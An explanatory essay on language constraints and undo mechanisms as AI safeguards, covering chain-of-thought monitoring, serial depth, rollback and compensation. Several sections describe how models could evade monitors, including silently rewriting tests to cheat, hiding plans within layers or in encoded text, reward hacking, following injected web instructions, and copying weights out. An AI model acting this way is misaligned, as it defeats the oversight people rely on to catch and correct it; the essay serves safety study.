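# Keeping AI to human-readable language and building in undo: what the two safeguards would and would not achieve

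## The two proposals and what each is meant to do

A language constraint requires an AI system's output, its reasoning or its messages to other AI systems to be in words people can read. An undo mechanism returns a system, or whatever the system has affected, to an earlier state. People who work on AI safety often propose the two together. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, did so in 2024 in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's release for his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He recommends that AI be "modifiable with 'undo' options, limitable, transparent and easy to understand in human language".

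He does not think this would make AI safe. In the same release he argues that people cannot permanently control a superintelligence (an AI more intelligent than they are), a position he has held since at least *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He recommends undo and human language as two of several ways to reduce the risk. People "may not ever get to 100% safe AI", he says, but they can make it safer in proportion to their effort, which is better than doing nothing. He also wants all AI sorted into controllable and uncontrollable kinds, and would consider limited moratoriums and partial bans.

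The list takes up one sentence of the release, with no definitions, but Yampolskiy's earlier work partly explains "limitable" and "modifiable". In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that control over an AI would include being able to disable particular abilities, such as driving or remembering faces, and to set any values for the system. He also wrote that if people put AI in control and come to regret it, there should be an "undo" button for that decision, and he complained that not every path under consideration has one. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, who expected a time when the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion and play no further special role. In an earlier interview, Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy had used undo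 as a test, asking of each possible meaning of "control" whether people who dislike what is happening could go back to how things were.

Engineers who build undo into AI products usually mean small reversals, such as cancelling an order or restoring last week's version of a model. Being able to do this is useful, but it is weak evidence that a society could take back a decision to hand control to AI.

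Yampolskiy also expresses doubts about his recommendation on language. His slides for Kentucky's legislature, *Future with AI* (2023), list comprehensibility and "unambiguous communication" among the tools for controlling AI. A few slides later, he cites a paper he wrote with William Howe whose title refers to the impossibility of unambiguous communication. These positions are consistent if the aim is only to lower the risk.

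Readable language helps people notice a fault, and undo helps them recover from it. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a model that can act by using software tools, to delete its old customer records. The agent misreads a date and is about to delete the current records as well. If its working notes are in English, a supervisor who reads them may catch the mistake before anything is lost. If nobody reads them, the notes achieve nothing and the company needs a backup. The backup is useful only if someone discovers the loss while the backup still exists.

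Neither safeguard gives the AI good aims. Yampolskiy's 2022 paper repeats a common division between capability control, which limits the harm a system can do (for example, by confining it or fitting an off switch), and motivational control, which tries to keep the system from having any desire to do harm. Readable language and undo are much closer to capability control. An agent with bad aims still has them when it writes in English and after someone reverses its last action. Returning the AI itself to an older version is a partial exception, because it can remove an aim that later training introduced, provided the older version was better.

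### What a language constraint can cover

Much of what a language model does involves no words. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the vectors using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. Words appear only at the end of each pass, so a rule about text does not constrain the arithmetic that produces each token. Publishing that arithmetic would not help an ordinary reader much. As Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute, sharing a network's weights "doesn't really tell a human anything".

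The final output, which is the answer or report a user receives, is the easiest part to restrict to human-readable language, and chatbots mostly meet this requirement already. Restricting only the output also does the least for safety, because a finished answer need not show how the model arrived at it.

A more demanding rule would cover the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action. On a long calculation, for example, the model writes down intermediate results and draws on them as it continues the text. Safety researchers care about this text because it can be read by a monitor, which is a person or another model that checks a model's reasoning or actions for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how accurately the monitor can use what it sees to predict a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model will cheat on a test.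 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle, and its many co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies at least two sources of this fragility. One is a change in reward-based training, in which developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, it does not directly favour readable reasoning. Another is a design change that makes the model reason in vectors, passing on intermediate results as lists of numbers instead of words.

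A strict language constraint would forbid reasoning in vectors. A looser one might allow it if the reasoning were translated into text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) raises the option of training a second model to translate the first one's reasoning into text that a monitor can use. The translation could be fluent but wrong, so someone would have to find a way to check it.

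A language requirement would also need to cover messages between AIs. Developers now build systems in which one model plans a job and assigns parts of it to others. The models can do this in ordinary prose, but they could also exchange vectors or drift into abbreviations that no outsider can follow. A rule that covered only the chain of thought would allow a model to reason in plain English and still send other models messages that people can't read.

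It also matters whether the reader is a person or an AI. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* leaves open whether an AI monitor might understand reasoning that people cannot. If so, some monitoring could still work without any language constraint, but people would have to rely on the monitor's account of what it had read.

### Readable, faithful and understood

Text is readable if its words are ordinary, faithful if it gives the real reasons for what the system did, and understood if a person grasps what it means. Text can easily have one of these properties without the others.

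In the 2021 interview, Yampolskiy described a system that weighs 100 facts about a loan applicant. If it refuses the loan, its explanation will probably mention one or two of them, such as bad credit. The applicant can understand that explanation, but it leaves out most of the facts behind the decision. A worse explanation could be written in ordinary words and still be neither faithful nor understandable. Suppose the bank's system refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but wrote, "We said no because the shape of your request does not sit well with the balance of your accounts." This omits the postcode, and the applicant can't tell what it means or what to change before applying again.

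The failure can also run the other way. A printout of all 100 facts, with the exact calculation applied to them, would be faithful, and hardly any applicant could use it. (Yampolskiy thinks the dilemma gets worse as systems become more capable, with explanations either too simple to be accurate or too complex for people to follow.)

A language constraint secures only readability, which a developer can check by looking at the text. Checking faithfulness requires finding out what drove the decision, for instance by changing only the postcode and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking understanding requires testing whether the applicant, or the bank's own staff, can predict what the system will do with the next case. A language constraint is therefore not enough to meet Yampolskiy's requirement of "easy to understand in human language".

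Monitoring may not need full faithfulness, though. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats monitorability as a more concrete alternative. It proposes two proxies that are easy to measure: legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, roughly whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer required. A chain of thought that leaves out half the model's reasons can still reveal a plan to steal a password. That is enough for a monitor that only has to catch the theft, but not for the loan applicant, who has a claim to the reasons themselves.

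### What an undo can cover

People may want to undo an action in the world, a change to the AI, or a release to the public. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents whose instructions change while they work, shows why actions are difficult to undo. It separates an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the world state, which is what the agent has changed outside itself. The epistemic state is data, so it can always be cut back to an earlier point, but whether a change to the world can be reversed depends on the action that caused it.

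Exact restoration puts back the earlier state in full, with no lasting effect on anyone else. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for it:

- There must be a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is undoing the action must already have the power to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

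An audit log, which records what happened, can meet the first requirement and fail the other two. An edit to a private file can meet all three if someone kept a copy of the original. Even then, restoring that copy can erase work a colleague added after the agent's edit. A public message no longer meets all three once an outsider reads it, because deleting it does not remove what the reader now knows.

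Compensation is a second action that makes up for the first without restoring the earlier state, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool use, traces the idea to the saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga breaks a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. For example, if a system books a flight and then fails to book the hotel, it cancels the flight. *POLAR* describes a recent adaptation, SagaLLM, that works out the offsetting actions when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order if something goes wrong.

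Researchers disagree about which actions can be compensated for. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary desktop software, counts a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation but classifies a completed financial settlement as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* calls an action irreversible only if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. By that definition, many payments would not be irreversible, because the recipient can send the money back. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the existence of a refund does not show that all the consequences are bounded. Someone who missed a rent payment while the money was gone may still owe a late fee after getting it back. Where neither restoration nor adequate compensation is available, the remaining protection is an approval gate, a rule that stops an action until a person or another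 system allows it.

A change to the AI looks easier to reverse. Developers can alter a model's weights by further training, rewrite the code around the model, or edit the memory that an agent keeps between sessions. Before each change, they can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model or system. Returning to a checkpoint or other saved state is called a rollback. Weights are numbers in a file, so reloading the old file restores the old weights exactly.

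It does not restore anything else. Suppose an agent makes a payment and its operator then restores it to a checkpoint from an hour earlier. The money is still gone, and the agent, which no longer has any record of the payment, may make it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system for this problem, ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses that record to constrain what a restored agent retries. A rollback would fall even further short of the undo that Yampolskiy had in mind in 2022. If people had put an AI in control of something important, a rollback would give them an earlier version of the AI, but they would still have to take back the authority they had given it, because that authority is not part of the checkpoint.

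A public release is the hardest of all to reverse, though how hard depends on its form. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, although the answers the model has already given stay wherever users put them. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and taking the file off its website does not remove those copies. Waghmare and Sufi hold that a backup cannot undo a disclosure. They were writing about the messages and files that agents handle, but the same reasoning applies to published weights, since the developer's own backup does not remove other people's copies. The developer can then only compensate, for example by warning the people whom the model puts at risk or helping them repair the weaknesses it can exploit.

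## The case for keeping AI reasoning in human language

Supporters of a language constraint think developers already have a useful safeguard and could easily lose it. Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper he led, recalls that early in deep learning, researchers expected AI agents to reason in vectors. People could have watched what such an agent did but not seen its goals or plans. Instead, the leading agents were built from models trained on human writing, and they work through problems in ordinary words before they act. "We were lucky," he says. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also treats the safety benefit as a coincidence, since developers introduced the written scratchpad to make models more capable.

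Monitoring an agent's written reasoning may reveal what the agent is about to do in time to block the action, substitute a safer one or have a person review it.

The chain of thought may also reveal more than the final answer. During training, developers usually score a reasoning model's answer but not its reasoning. An answer that discloses cheating will score badly, so the model learns to leave the disclosure out. Including it in the chain of thought doesn't lower the score. Korbak and colleagues therefore expect the reasoning to contain information, such as an intention to misbehave, that the answer omits.

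### The argument from serial depth

Supporters also have a theoretical reason to expect models to keep writing out their reasoning on hard tasks. It is based on serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the last, that a model can take without writing anything readable.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts that number at around 100 for leading models. Suppose a model has exactly 100 layers and can do one step of a task in each. Its task has 1,000 steps, with no shortcut, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

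1. To produce one token, the model runs its vectors through all 100 layers. That completes at most 100 steps.
2. The model now has no layers left. In a standard transformer, vectors only move upwards. A layer can use what lower layers computed, for this token or for earlier ones, but layer 1 can never use what layer 100 computed.
3. Text is the only way back down. When the model writes a token, that token enters at layer 1 on the next pass. If the model has written down the result of step 100, it can go on to step 101.
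4. The whole task therefore takes at least ten passes, and intermediate results have to go through text at least nine times.

The real number of tokens would usually be much higher, because each token carries so little information. A model that chooses from 150,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits per token, roughly enough for a five-digit number. An intermediate result such as a half-finished plan for breaking into a server would probably take several sentences.

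Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory. They think many of the most severe harms would require long planning, such as an AI copying its own weights to an outside computer without anyone noticing. If so, at least part of the plan would have to appear in the text.

This shows only that useful information goes through the text, and people might still be unable to understand it. A model could in principle write "banana" to mean that a stolen password had worked. Supporters reply that models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which teaches them to use words roughly as people do. They call this the natural language prior. Together with the argument about layers, it gives what Korbak and colleagues call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default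 people can understand what it writes.

Layers are an imprecise unit because engineers can disagree about which operations make up one layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) avoid this problem by breaking a model's arithmetic into simple operations on one or two numbers. They then count the operations in the longest chain between one readable point and the next. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate depths from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, because someone might find a shallower way to do the same calculation.

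Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors and S is the length of the text in tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. For the 100-layer model, with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. The model can write for 1,000 passes without exceeding a depth of 8,600, because the count restarts at each readable token. If it spent those 1,000 passes reasoning in vectors, the depth would be about 8.6 million.

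Supporters care so much about the design of the model because a change of design could add far more hidden depth at once than making ordinary transformers bigger, which adds it slowly. Among openly available models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues find none with a hidden depth above 17,000.

The argument is weaker for tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence but don't. A person following a trail through 1,000 boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open, has to open them one at a time. A model that handles all the boxes at once could work out where two moves lead from every box, then use those results to find where four moves lead, and so on. Ten rounds of doubling cover 1,024 moves, which could fit within 100 layers without the model writing anything. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves more generally that a transformer whose depth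 grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can tell whether a path connects two points in a network.

So the number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to what a model must write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed but unproven conjectures, some problems have no such shortcut, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. This helps the supporters' case, since they most want to see plans. But these results describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular plan to steal data would fit inside 8,600 operations.

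The argument also assumes that results can return to the first layer only as readable text, which isn't true of some designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a memory that stores vectors between conversations would leave the depth with no fixed limit, because each conversation could build on hidden work from the last. A technique called recurrent depth also increases the depth, though OpenAI says it limited the technique in its GPT-6 Astra model (Fortune, 2026).

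How much of a model's reasoning is hidden can depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it in rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of its unreadable computation at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't read the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can. The architecture is the same in both calculations, so someone has to examine the drafts to judge whether they are readable.

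### What a model must write and what it tends to write

The serial-depth argument covers only tasks that a model cannot complete without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this the "necessity to think out loud" and distinguish it from a propensity to do so even when the task does not require it. For example, a model might be able to multiply two small numbers in a single pass and still show its working. A monitor can use that working, but the model would do the task just as well if it stopped showing it.

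This distinction affects how much a developer can conclude when a monitor finds nothing. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 chains of thought and finds no plan to steal customer data. If the theft would require long planning in readable text, this is good evidence that no agent was planning it. If an agent could do it with one obvious command, the result is much weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, especially once people routinely give AI systems high-stakes work. For example, an agent that already has permission to delete a company's database can do so without an elaborate plan.

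Still, models often do write down what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models exploited flaws in their scoring, sabotaged work or obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Their reasoning contained lines such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Researchers have also used the chain of thought to spot models that only appeared to share their developers' goals, and to find faulty tests, such as ones in which a model had memorised the answer or recognised that it was under evaluation. Korbak and colleagues do not know how often the models in these cases needed to write out their reasoning and how often they merely tended to. The difference matters because training could remove a tendency much more easily than a need that comes from the architecture.

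In his talk, Korbak says that models often fail when told to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning. He also thinks that critics overstate how often written reasoning is unfaithful, because they tend to use questions that a model can answer without it. On those questions, the written reasoning can make no difference to the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two studies that used harder tasks, on which the model did well only if it wrote out its reasoning. The models struggled to do the task and evade a monitor at the same time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still expect that deliberate further training would eventually teach a model to do both, since in theory a transformer can hide messages in its text that no monitor can detect.

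### Why supporters advise against training on the reasoning

If a monitor can spot a plan to cheat, a developer may want to penalise such plans during training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI examined this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Korbak and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that a monitor can catch more misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought than by watching actions alone, and for a warning that training on the reasoning may make it a less faithful account of how the model reached its decision. In his talk, Korbak says more bluntly that using a chain-of-thought monitor to set the reward in training compromises monitorability.

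For example, suppose a model gets one point if its code passes a set of tests and loses one point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. Honest attempts pass a fifth of the time, so they earn 0.2 points on average. The model can also cheat by rewriting the tests so that any code passes. This earns it nothing if it writes out the plan first, because the penalty cancels the reward, but it earns the full point if it doesn't mention the plan.

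Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so this scheme favours silent cheating over honest work. The penalty could still work as the developer intended if the model never happens to try cheating silently, or if the cheat is so complicated that the model has to write about it. But the developer will see fewer flagged plans whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. After training against the monitor, the developer can no longer rely on it to tell which has happened.

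Developers are therefore advised to leave the chain of thought out of the training score. They can still use the monitor to stop an action or call in a person, and they can fix the tests that let the model cheat. But Korbak and colleagues, again citing Baker's work, warn that repeatedly using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks may, over many training runs, select for models whose cheating the monitor misses.

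Developers can also make the reasoning less informative without meaning to. A reward for brevity may lead a model to drop steps that a monitor needs. Training that polishes final answers may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Publishing the chain of thought would let users report problems, but it would also give developers a reason to make the text presentable. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against publishing it.

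Korbak and colleagues do not treat the advice as absolute. Some training on reasoning might make models reason more safely, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in a model's aims. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends much the same in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Korbak and colleagues also suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training, which would use an undo mechanism to support a language constraint.

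To hold a model's reasoning strictly to English, a developer could penalise garbled text or sudden changes of language, but that means training on the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues urge caution even with this kind of training. A penalty for unreadable words seems less dangerous than a penalty for admitting to a plan, because it does not single out the evidence a monitor is looking for, but it still rewards the model for how its reasoning looks.

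### Messages between AIs and the 2017 negotiation bots

The serial-depth argument also applies to groups of agents. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, agents that send each other text have no more hidden depth than one agent on a single pass, because every message is readable. If the agents send vectors instead, a long calculation can continue from one agent to the next without ever appearing as readable text. Ten of the 100-layer models, each doing one pass and sending its vectors to the next, would have a combined depth of about 86,000 operations instead of 8,600.

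Agents can also drift away from English while still using English words. Facebook researchers found this in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), for which they built bots that negotiated over how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, adding up to ten points, and both bots scored zero if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them fluent but poor at bargaining, because they gave in too readily. The researchers then had the bots practise on each other, rewarding them for the points they won.

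When the researchers updated both bots during practice, the bots' language diverged from human English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and the other bot could have the rest. The bots had come to state numbers by repeating a word. The score did not reward proper English, and since both bots were learning, each could adapt to the other's shorthand.

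Lewis and colleagues kept the bots' language close to English in two ways. They stopped updating one bot once it had learned to imitate people, so the other had to bargain with a partner that used human language. They also returned to the human conversations during training, making one update towards imitating people after every four towards winning points. The resulting bot beat the imitation-only bot by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2, and its language moved only slightly away from the human examples. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts what people write, was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitation-only bot.

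The Telegraph reported in a headline that Facebook had shut down the robots after they invented their own language, and Gadgets 360 wrote in *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* that "things got out of hand". Facebook had itself written that the bots "developed their own language for negotiating", but the alarm had no basis. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Mike Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking site. The team had stopped some experiments and changed the training because it wanted bots that could negotiate with people, which they couldn't do in a private shorthand.

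The episode modestly supports a language constraint. It shows that drift can be an ordinary result of rewarding only the outcome, and that developers can limit it if they decide to. It also shows that readable messages can mislead a reader who does not know the bot's private values. Some of the bots that kept to English had learned to ask for items that were worthless to them so they could later give them up as a supposed concession.

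Today's language models have learned from far more human writing than the 2017 bots had, which should make them less prone to drift. In early 2026, posts asking for private channels caused alarm when they appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The models behind those agents were no longer learning from their exchanges, and Kahn thinks they were mostly imitating science fiction and the way people write online. But he expects that agents that learn much more through rewards, and have to cooperate, might develop private ways of communicating. Korbak and colleagues say that reasoning models already rely heavily on rewards for outcomes, so the 2017 result may matter more for them than for the Moltbook agents.

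### What supporters concede

Korbak and colleagues say that chain-of-thought monitoring will miss some misbehaviour. Even on a hard task, where some reasoning has to appear in the text, a model could write the harmless part and do the incriminating part within its layers. As models become able to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require written reasoning. A model that can detect monitoring might also omit or disguise its plans. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against a false sense of safety, particularly on tasks that a model could do without writing out its reasoning.

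Low serial depth does not solve these problems. It forces long reasoning through a channel that started out as human language, but Sheffield and colleagues count that channel as readable even if later training has made the text hard to understand. They do this so that developers can calculate a design's depth before training it. Checking whether people can still follow the finished model's reasoning requires separate tests.

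AIs can also write more than people can read. *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a scenario in which thousands of AIs write millions of pages, and people can check this text only by using other AIs, which also make mistakes.

For these reasons, Korbak and colleagues recommend the method only as an addition to other safety work. They worry that a firm promise to preserve today's chains of thought could hinder something better, such as training that improves how models reason. They would prefer several kinds of monitoring with different weaknesses, so that one may catch misbehaviour that another misses.

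## The case for building undo into AI systems

Even supporters of monitoring accept that it will miss some misbehaviour, which is why it helps to be able to undo what an AI system has done. Developers can't list every error an agent might make before they release it, but they can try to make most errors recoverable. Joel Fokou takes this view in *PARALLAX* (2026), a design for running AI agents more safely. His system checks every action before it runs, but he expects new kinds of attack and ambiguous cases to get past any checks, so he also wants a way to reverse the damage.

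Undo is attractive mainly because nobody has to foresee the error. Restoring a copy of a customer database works the same way whether the damage came from a misread date, a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or a fault nobody had imagined. Undo also covers mistakes in the instructions. If a shop tells an agent to shorten its product descriptions and then dislikes the result, it can go back to the old text, even though a monitor had nothing to report because the agent did as it was told.

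### What a reversible choice is worth

Economists have a general argument for keeping choices reversible, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper on decisions about wild land, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer who waits to clear a forest can still clear it later, but if the forest is cleared and people then learn that it was worth more standing, they can't get it back. When useful information is on its way, the choice that leaves both possibilities open has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value or simply option value.

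Suppose a company is deciding whether to hand its billing to an AI agent. The agent would save £10,000 in the first year. In the second year, there is a 60% chance that it saves £60,000 and a 40% chance that its errors cost £80,000. By the end of the first year the company will know which to expect, either from its own accounts or from other firms that use the agent. It has three plans to choose from:

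- It can switch now and scrap the old billing system. The second year is then worth 0.6 × £60,000 − 0.4 × £80,000, or £4,000 on average. With the first year's saving, the plan is worth £14,000.
- It can wait a year and switch only if the news is good. It gives up the first year's saving, and the plan is worth 0.6 × £60,000, or £36,000.
- It can switch now but keep the old system, so that it can go back if the news is bad. This plan is worth £10,000 + £36,000, or £46,000.

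The ability to go back is worth £32,000, the difference between the first plan and the third. But the company should pay no more than £10,000 to keep the old system, because above that cost waiting is the better plan. Waiting is also better than switching now if going back is impossible. A company that didn't account for what it would learn would wrongly value waiting at only £4,000, the average result of switching in the second year, and would scrap its old system straight away.

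Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result, which in simplified notation is:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the later benefits of the two choices, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the value of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the value of choosing before it. The difference can't be negative, because someone who has heard the news can always make the choice they would have made without it. In the billing example, the difference is £36,000 − £4,000, again £32,000. The result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, because the company in the example cares only about its average return.

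The value of being able to go back depends, however, on the company learning of the errors. If its auditors would notice them only half the time, there is a 20% chance that the company carries on and loses £80,000, and the ability to go back is worth £16,000 instead of £32,000. If the auditors would never notice, it is worth nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

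According to the same chapter, waiting can also do permanent damage. Postponing action on climate change, for example, allows more warming. A hospital that waits for better evidence about a diagnostic AI can't go back and treat the patients it missed in the meantime. This is a reason to prefer undo to delay where both are possible, because the hospital could use the AI now and still withdraw it later.

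The formula doesn't show that the benefit is large. The OECD chapter finds few real measurements, and it describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly. Nobody has reliable figures for the probabilities in AI either. The argument supports giving up something to have an undo, but a developer would have to estimate how much in each case.

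### How engineers build an undo

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to launch a new product. The agent has to update the price list, book a delivery van, charge 40 customers who ordered in advance, and email them. An undo for this job needs several parts.

1. The system saves the earlier state. Before the agent overwrites the price list, the system makes a copy, called a snapshot. Fokou's software does this before it overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration. It keeps the snapshots where the agent can't alter them, since otherwise a faulty agent could ruin the copy as well.
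2. The system logs each change in order, with the time and the thing that changed. Without a log, the shop might have the old price list but not know that the agent had also booked a van.
3. For some changes, the system can run an inverse action instead of restoring a copy. If the agent moved 10,000 photographs into a new folder, the system can move them back. Inverses are easy to get wrong, though. If the agent raised a £100 price by 10%, cutting the new price by 10% gives £99, so the log has to record the old price.
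4. If the job fails halfway, the system chains compensations together. Suppose the payment service breaks down after the agent has charged 25 of the 40 customers. The system refunds those 25, cancels the van and restores the old price list. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.
5. The system puts an approval gate before anything it can't reverse. Here, that means the email.

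*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines the fourth step more formally. The system starts with a checkpoint and a list of every action since then that had an outside effect. It runs a compensating action for each one, if one is available, and returns the agent to the checkpoint. Some actions can't be compensated for. If the van company doesn't accept cancellations, the shop still has to pay for a van it doesn't need. A compensating action can also fail. The payment service may still be down when the system tries to issue refunds, so the system has to record which refunds went through and retry only the others.

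Fokou acknowledges that his principle of reversible execution covers only what is within the system's control. It can't reverse a sent email, a published message or a request to another company's service, so he recommends human approval for these irreversible actions. His software refuses an action if nobody answers the approval request within five minutes. It also limits the number of requests, so that an attacker can't wear people down until they approve everything by reflex. He accepts that an agent whose actions need approval can work only as fast as people respond.

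The snapshots are also limited, because by default the software keeps only 100 of them, for up to 30 days. An agent that overwrote 150 files in an afternoon could therefore leave the shop unable to restore the first 50. Fokou reports that his system blocked 98.9% of 280 staged attacks, but that result measures the screening, not how well the system restores things afterwards.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers test a rollback before they need it. An agent's old instructions may not work with its new tools, or with a memory whose format has changed. The paper also recommends that developers identify irreversible actions before enabling an update, and control those actions more strictly.

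An agent can also use rollback to correct its own work. A plain restore would erase its memory of the failure, so *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its surroundings together but keeps a separate memory of failed attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool to call when it thinks its approach has failed. The agent has to give a reason, and it returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The tool should help an agent that knows it is stuck, but it offers little protection against one that is confidently wrong or intends harm, because such an agent has no reason to call it.

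Few researchers have built any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, finds some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines corrections to an agent's memory, compensation for half-finished jobs, and the reversal of completed actions such as payments, so probably fewer can reverse a payment. The survey also notes that two widely used tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

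### Undo that depends on other people

The shop can take snapshots of its own files by itself, but it needs a bank's help to recover a payment. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues therefore propose shared "rollback infrastructure", which would include ways to void or reverse an agent's actions and to request a reversal. Parts of it already exist, since banks void fraudulent transactions and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues want similar arrangements in areas that lack them. They also want existing ones to handle more requests, because attackers may start hijacking agents in large numbers.

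They think rollbacks could protect outsiders as well as the agent's owner. If one agent sends others a message that hijacks them and makes them pass it on, whoever runs the messaging service could delete the message before it spreads further. Rollbacks might also make people more willing to let their agents trade. Two people could agree to reverse a sale if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

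Businesses that have to carry out the reversals may resist, because an online merchant finds it harder to predict demand if agents keep cancelling orders, and someone has to check each request. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits justify it, as the United States already does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. They also accept that no such system can undo a physical injury caused by a robot, so prevention or compensation would have to deal with those cases.

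Their most serious concern is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences of a mistake. If rollbacks are easy to get, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents. This also weakens the option-value argument. The billing calculation assumed that the chance of serious errors would stay at 40% whether or not the company could go back. A company that could easily go back might test the agent less, and its customers would then receive more wrong bills, a harm that the calculation leaves out. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance, for example by making users pay a premium or part of the cost of each rollback.

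### Training an agent to prefer reversible actions

Developers could also train an agent to avoid irreversible actions in the first place. An early and influential proposal came from DeepMind, where Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, added a penalty to the agent's score:

total score = task reward − β × penalty

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. To calculate the penalty, the researchers compare the current state of the world, c, with a baseline state, b, such as the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing:

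penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states s of the world. R(b; s) measures how easily the agent could get from the baseline to state s, and R(c; s) measures the same from the current state. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent could get there at all and 0 if it couldn't. The penalty is then the share of possible states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from the current state.

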